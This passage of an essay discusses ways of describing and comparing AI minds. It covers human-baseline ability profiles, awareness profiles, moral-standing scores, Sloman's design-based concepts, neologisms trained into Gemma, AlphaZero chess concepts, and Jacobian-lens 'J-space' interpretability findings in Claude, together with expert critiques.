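Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. If nearly everyone recognises between 98 and 100 of 100 everyday objects, a system that recognises 97 falls below almost the whole sample. Under a standard based on the lowest score in a profile, this result alone would keep the system from counting as human-level. All systems that beat every person get the same percentile, however much they differ. Comparing percentiles between people and machines also still requires measurement invariance, because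 without it equal scores may not mean equal ability.

Defenders of these schemes can answer part of this criticism. Many people who ask about human-level AI want to know whether a machine could match or replace a person, and a human yardstick is right for that question. For example, an employer who needs someone to answer letters doesn't need LiDAR. But the job may well require an ability that nearly all adults have and the machine lacks, because people designed the job for other people.

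The reply justifies the choice of a human list, but it doesn't show that the scores predict who can be replaced. Hendrycks and colleagues say their scores don't directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical work, and that nobody should deploy a system without testing it on the actual job. The reply also doesn't justify using a human list for other questions, such as whether a machine could do harm in ways that no person could, because the abilities missing from the list may be the important ones there.

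### Profiles without a human standard

A profile can describe a system's abilities without using people as the standard. Meertens and colleagues propose profiles of awareness, which they define as a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. They prefer this to asking whether machines are conscious, because awareness in their sense comes in degrees and implies nothing about what a system feels. A thermostat doesn't qualify as aware, because it responds to temperature but can't adapt its response or combine the temperature reading with other information.

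They suggest five dimensions, mainly for robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

- Spatial awareness concerns distances, directions and positions.
- Temporal awareness concerns order, duration and change.
- Self-awareness, in a minimal sense, concerns the system's own physical state, such as damage to a part.
- Metacognitive awareness concerns its own processing, for example how confident it should be.
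- Agentive awareness concerns the actions open to it in a situation.

Each dimension covers several abilities, and testers choose tasks for each ability that suit the system being tested. A swarm of delivery robots and a fruit-picking gripper might both need spatial awareness, but testing the gripper in a maze would be pointless. Meertens and colleagues ask for several tasks per ability and, like Voudouris and colleagues, take their approach from animal research.

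A system can be ahead of another on every dimension of an ability profile and still do the job less well. In an experiment with robots that handled boxes, some robots knew only which quarter of the area a box was in, while others knew its exact location. Some could detect that they had a fault, and others could also diagnose it. The robots with the most information of both kinds were not the most efficient. This is why Meertens and colleagues ask whether a system is "just aware enough" for its task.

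Their profiles are hypothetical too, and they leave the choice of tasks and measures to others. They consider comparisons between machines and living things the hardest kind, and don't claim to know how to make them.

### From intelligence to moral standing

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses five externally observable traits to decide which future AI systems to count as candidates for moral consideration. These traits are consistent goals, a stable personality, complex interaction with an environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence or mental flexibility.

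Each trait gets 1, 2 or 3 points. Shiller adds the points, squares the sum and divides by 225, the highest possible result, to get a "degree of mindedness". He squares the sum because he thinks the traits reinforce one another. A system that scores 1 on every trait gets 25/225, or 11%. Raising only its intelligence score to 3 gives 49/225, or 22%. If the other four traits already score 3, the same increase in intelligence raises the result from 75% to 100%.

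This turns a profile back into a single number, using equal weights that are easy to dispute. The number measures how much a system looks like something with moral standing, and Shiller doesn't claim that it measures moral standing itself. He includes intelligence because it correlates with perceived moral status among animals.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why it is risky to infer from that appearance what a system is owed. If intelligence matters morally for its own sake, a machine that fails many tests people find easy could still deserve consideration, and we might overlook it because its ability profile is so unfamiliar. If intelligence matters only as a sign of something else, such as sentience (the capacity to have experiences like pain), the inference relies on a correlation that may not hold for machines.

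If intelligence and sentience can occur separately in machines, a model's reasoning score, whether high or low, is poor evidence of whether it can suffer. Giving a language model an IQ test raises a similar problem, since the score predicts other abilities only because those abilities are correlated in people.

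## Forming new concepts from how a system works

Ability profiles mostly take their headings from human psychology, so they have no place for anything a machine has that people lack. The British philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman proposed instead that researchers first find out what designs a mind could have, and then name the states that each design makes possible.

### Designs and the states they allow

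A computer that switches between many programs can "thrash", or spend more time switching than working. A pocket calculator can't thrash, because it does one calculation at a time. The word has an exact meaning because engineers know how such computers divide their time.

Sloman thought mental words could work like this. A former doctoral student of his, who writes as luccogzest, recounts in *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* that by 1984 Sloman was urging researchers to study the "space of possible minds", the range of designs that animals, people and machines could have. Each design supports its own family of states and processes.

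Sloman compared this with chemistry. People could tell gold from lead long before anyone knew what atoms contain. The theory of atomic structure then explained what makes them different elements (the number of protons in the nucleus) and why some elements, such as neon and argon, behave alike. In the same way, a theory of designs could show which mental states are possible, which everyday words lump different states together, and which states have no name yet.

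Alarms are a good example. In a shorter essay, *Beyond “Is AI Intelligent?”*, luccogzest describes them as mechanisms that detect something urgent and redirect whatever the system is doing. Designs differ in how far the signal travels. The right-hand column adds an example of each case.

| What the alarm can reach | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Only the next action | Flinching |
| Deliberation already under way | Dropping a plan halfway through |
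| A process that monitors the deliberation | Wondering whether the whole plan was a mistake |

Everyday speech might call all of these "fear". The design also suggests a state with no everyday name, which luccogzest calls "perturbance". It occurs when pressing motives keep capturing attention and disrupting other activities. A system can be perturbed only if it has several motives and an attention process that they can interrupt, so we can check a machine for these features before asking whether the word applies to it.

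The comparison with chemistry has limits. Elements differ mainly in one number, whereas luccogzest lists differences in layers of control, the mechanisms within them, the connections between them, and how the system represents information. These are unlikely to fit into one table. Chemists also had most of their table before they understood atoms. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements by weight and behaviour in 1869. The study of minds may also have to start with careful study of behaviour.

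Another difficulty with language models is that engineers specify the layers and the attention formula, but training determines most of what a model does with them. In Sloman's tradition, "architecture" includes organisation that a system acquires by learning. The engineers' specification doesn't describe that organisation, so researchers have to look for it inside the trained model.

### The case for new words

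Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that much of what researchers find in AI systems won't match any existing word. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, and they expect a closer look to reveal differences even in the overlap.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give an example from 2017, when OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". They would label the concept "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined. For a concept outside the overlap between human and machine concepts, they point to the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players. They suspect a general pattern behind the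 move, but nobody has identified it.

A new word is useful only at the right level of detail. "Doomscrolling" caught on because it names something specific that comes up often. People would rarely need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word as broad as "thing" gives a listener almost no information. The same applies to descriptions of a network. A complete list of its calculations is too detailed to be useful, while "AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position" is too vague to help anyone predict a move.

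The argument depends on human and machine concepts overlapping only partly, which not everyone accepts. Some expect the differences to disappear as models grow. This view has some support from the finding that strong language models relate concepts in similar ways, though that finding concerns models more than people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer that people still can't understand why a tiny change to a picture or prompt sometimes changes a model's response completely, and that machines with superhuman skills will have more concepts we lack.

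Another objection is that ordinary language can already describe any concept, if necessary at length. "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" largely concedes this, but replies that replacing "house" with a description every time would be hopeless, and that short words combine into new ones such as "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that we *can't* understand AI without them.

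### Training a word into a model

Their method for teaching a model a new word has four steps.

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary. The list of numbers that represents it can start as a copy of the list for some unrelated word.
2. Put the new word into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer."
3. Pair each request with an answer that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't.
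4. Adjust the new word's numbers until the first kind of answer becomes more probable and the second less so. Everything else in the model stays as it was.

Because the other weights never change, the model responds exactly as before to any text without the new word.

The first experiments used Gemma, a small Google model. When test requests asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, the ordinary model never gave an answer of the requested length. With a trained word in place of "ensure", many more answers had the requested length. Another trained word was meant to make repeated answers more varied. In a test of this word, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)^10). The ordinary model mostly guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number within a hundred tries. The new word raised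 this chance substantially.

These words convey human wishes to a machine, while a third experiment tried to convey a machine's standard to people. Gemma graded its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When asked for an "extremely" good answer in this new sense, Gemma produced answers that it graded 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not" good one. Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, which fits the low grades it often gave its own refusals. People learned something about the model's standard by reading the answers, not from the word itself.

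In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can explain such a word. They trained words for seven simple concepts into a newer Gemma model, then asked the model twelve questions about each word. Another model condensed the answers into an instruction. They also asked for synonyms. To check an explanation, they substituted it for the new word and measured whether it had the same effect.

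The table shows how much of the gap each version closed between the model's normal answers and the training examples. For example, the model's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a version that averaged 22 would close half the gap.

| Concept | New word | Model's explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
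| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Most of the words worked very well, and so did several of the model's explanations of them, although nobody had trained it to describe the words. The method also worked for more specific concepts from a standard test set. For four out of five of these, such as answers full of references to islands, the new word did about as well as a full description of the concept.

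New words can also be combined. The researchers trained three together, for answers that are short, that contain many numbers, or that a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. The third is the closest the experiments come to a concept that people lack, since nobody can tell by reading an answer what probability Gemini assigns it. With the new word, 67% of answers met that condition, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The examples worked better for short answers, with 92% meeting the condition compared with 74% for the new word. When the researchers requested all three properties at once, the new words had a higher combined score than the examples, but it was only 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.39.

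### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can acquire a machine's concept comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Earlier studies of chess programs had found traces of human concepts such as king safety. Lisa Schut, Kim and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that human players don't have.

The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and searched for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the two. They kept only concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on example positions and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions. They counted a concept as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

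Four grandmasters took part. According to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, all four had won a world championship title of some kind. The grandmasters first tried puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and finally tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

The study had only four players, and since all of them received the teaching, practice with unusual puzzles may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also chose the people most likely to succeed, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider sensible because learners can only take in a concept that lies just beyond what they already understand. A beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same positions.

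The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without a name for what they were learning. So people can pick up a machine's concept before anyone has a word for it. A word would later help players discuss the concept without setting up a board.

### Finding and naming features inside a model

Researchers who look for concepts inside language models often begin with one that people already have, such as the past tense. They train a simple program, called a probe, to detect that concept in the model's internal activity, so a probe can only find concepts that someone thought to look for.

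Another method, the sparse autoencoder, doesn't require a list of concepts. It trains a second network to rebuild the model's activity from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time. The features come without names, so researchers collect the texts in which a feature is most active, and a person or another language model labels what those texts have in common. Researchers can then test the label by changing the feature, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the features for Texas and California. A label based only on the strongest examples may not fit the many weaker ones.

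Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that supplies the labels itself. Their "Jacobian lens" finds patterns of activity that prepare Claude to say a particular word. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

- h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token at position t.
- h_final,t′ is the list at the top layer, at the same position or a later one.
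- The fraction measures how much the top list changes when someone changes the lower one very slightly.
- The average covers many positions in a thousand texts.

Multiplying a layer's activity by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words the activity generally prepares the model to say, now or later.

The lens averages the effect of a small push across texts. Suppose a push in one direction changes the score for "spider" by 2, 1, 3 and 2 in four texts. The average is 2, so the push generally raises the score. A push in another direction changes the score by 5, −3, −2 and 0. Its effect is large in the first text, but the average is 0, so the lens does not pick it up.

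Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for patterns made up of a few such directions, usually no more than 25. Claude normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" in the J-space with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 such questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

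One swap can also affect several answers. After the researchers replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

The most informative results are the cases where a swap failed to change what the model did. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" in the passage's language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so information about the language evidently reached the continuation by some other route. Line length gave a similar result. When the model only had to break lines at the right place, the lens showed no numbers, and a swap of numbers didn't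 move the break. When someone asked for the length, numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer.

### The property and its name

Some patterns of activity in the model raise the probability of particular words. Changing these patterns alters what the model reports and how it answers questions that need an unstated intermediate step, but has much less effect on several other tasks. The patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

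The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain. On this theory, many specialised processes work separately and unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues claim that something in the model functions similarly, and take no position on whether the model has experiences. They also point out that a transformer has no clearly separate specialised processes and lacks the brain's loops.

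*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic, some supportive and some more cautious. Dehaene and Naccache, two founders of the modern version of global workspace theory, see many parallels but note that about 25 active directions is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Later analyses reduced this difference, since several directions often belong to one idea and the number of separate ideas seems to be around six.

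In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors separate three claims that the word "workspace" runs together.

1. Some of the model's representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible use.
2. These representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
3. The stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, with a limited capacity, which connects specialised modules and sends them all the same information.

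They consider the first claim well supported and the second plausible but unproven. The third requires modules, but nobody has shown that the model has them, and they may be an idealisation even for the brain. They don't object to the name "global workspace", but a reader who sees only the name will probably assume that all three claims are true.

The description can become even broader when a result reaches the public. In a summary, Anthropic writes that without the J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", a human category that the experiments didn't measure as such. The model got much worse at analogies, translation, writing sonnets and questions with hidden steps. Its scores on a broad multiple-choice exam hardly changed, and it did much better at mathematics when it could write out its steps.

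### Where such terms can go wrong

The concepts researchers find in a model depend partly on the method they use. The Jacobian lens is one of several methods for reading words from a model's layers. The older logit lens agrees with it in the last few layers but is unreliable in earlier ones. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps. A researcher who used only the tuned lens might never see the intermediate concept "spider" before the answer 8.

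The Jacobian lens also finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers. Those layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read them. To check, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model mixtures of two country names and measured its activity without the lens. In early layers the activity changed gradually with the mixture, but from about the depth where the lens starts to work, it switched sharply from one country to the other. Two methods locate the boundary at about the same depth, which is much better evidence than either result alone. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has also repeated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

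A more serious problem is that labels can reintroduce human concepts. The lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary, most of which people use as words or parts of words. A concept that no token expresses will appear as a few related words or not at all. Butlin and his co-authors give simpler examples of tokens not matching concepts, such as "sheepdog", which may take several tokens, and "dog" and "chien", which have separate tokens but the same meaning. So the method is least suited to the concepts that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim most want to name, those that machines have and people don't.

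Human words also tempt readers to explain a model the way they would explain a person. After Claude failed to suppress a thought as instructed, the lens sometimes showed "damn". Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the way people monitor their own errors. The lens shows that the model was in a state that makes "damn" more likely, but not whether that state helps it notice or correct mistakes. The word makes that question easy to overlook. Adding a small M to "sentiment" or "good" only partly solves this problem, because readers still see the human word first.

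Finally, a word can control a model's behavior without describing it. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to make Gemma give single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of that word, one reply was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because no English speaker would take it to mean "brief".

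Their other results show that how well a word describes an answer can differ from how well it controls the answer's length. "Lengthy" describes long answers to a person, but asking Gemma for a lengthy answer closed only 13% of the gap. "Identical" has nothing to do with brevity, yet it closed 57% of the gap to short answers. It was listed as a synonym for the short-answer word, along with "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The researchers had started the short-answer word's numbers from those of "accurate", so the list may reflect that starting point as much as what the word had come to mean.

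A good score for an explanation doesn't prove that the explanation is correct. Gemma explained the trained word for wrong answers partly as an instruction to give random words or strings of characters. That instruction closed 127% of the gap, more than the trained word did. But random characters would count as a wrong answer even if the trained word had produced fluent, plausible mistakes. Researchers would need to compare the answers themselves, as well as their scores for wrongness, to tell these two kinds of wrong answer apart.

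### What a good new term needs

These failures suggest four requirements. A good term should state the level it describes, such as behaviour, an internal pattern or an entire design. It should come with a test that could show where it doesn't apply. It should predict something beyond the cases that suggested it. A term meant for comparing different kinds of mind should also apply to more than one architecture.

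| Candidate | Level | Test | Success beyond the first cases | Systems it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lack", meaning brief | Behaviour | Count the sentences | Also shortened Gemini's answers | Two language models so far |
| J-space content | Internal activity | Swap it and check the answers | Affected many kinds of question, but often failed for numbers | Several language models |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Internal activity and choice of moves | Set new puzzles | Helped players in new positions | A chess program and four people |
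| Perturbance | Design | Look for motives that repeatedly interrupt attention | Not yet known | In principle, any system with the required parts |

The chess concepts do best on the last requirement, but they cover only a small part of one game. Nobody knows whether the grandmasters represent them as AlphaZero does. The definition of the J-space requires a vocabulary of tokens, so it can't apply directly to a brain or to AlphaZero. A wider comparison would require restating the finding without the lens.

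The Spanish passage suggests one way to do that. We could say that a system makes "split use" of a piece of information if a single change to that information alters some of the behaviour that depends on it but not the rest. This describes how information flows, whatever the system is made of. We can test for split use by making the change and comparing the behaviours.

The term would fit the model that called a Spanish passage French and went on writing Spanish. It might also fit people. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 1995 experiment in which a visual illusion affected how large an object looked to people, but not how they reached for it. Later researchers have disputed that result, which helpfully shows that the term could turn out not to apply.

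"Split use" also makes predictions. If the model uses a separate source of information to continue the passage, its spelling and grammar should stay Spanish after the swap too, even in texts that nobody has tried yet. If the illusion really doesn't affect how people's hands move, their grip should stay accurate with other illusions of size. If further experiments found no such pattern, and each behaviour needed its own explanation for why it did or didn't change, "split use" would only be a name for a few striking results, and researchers should drop it.
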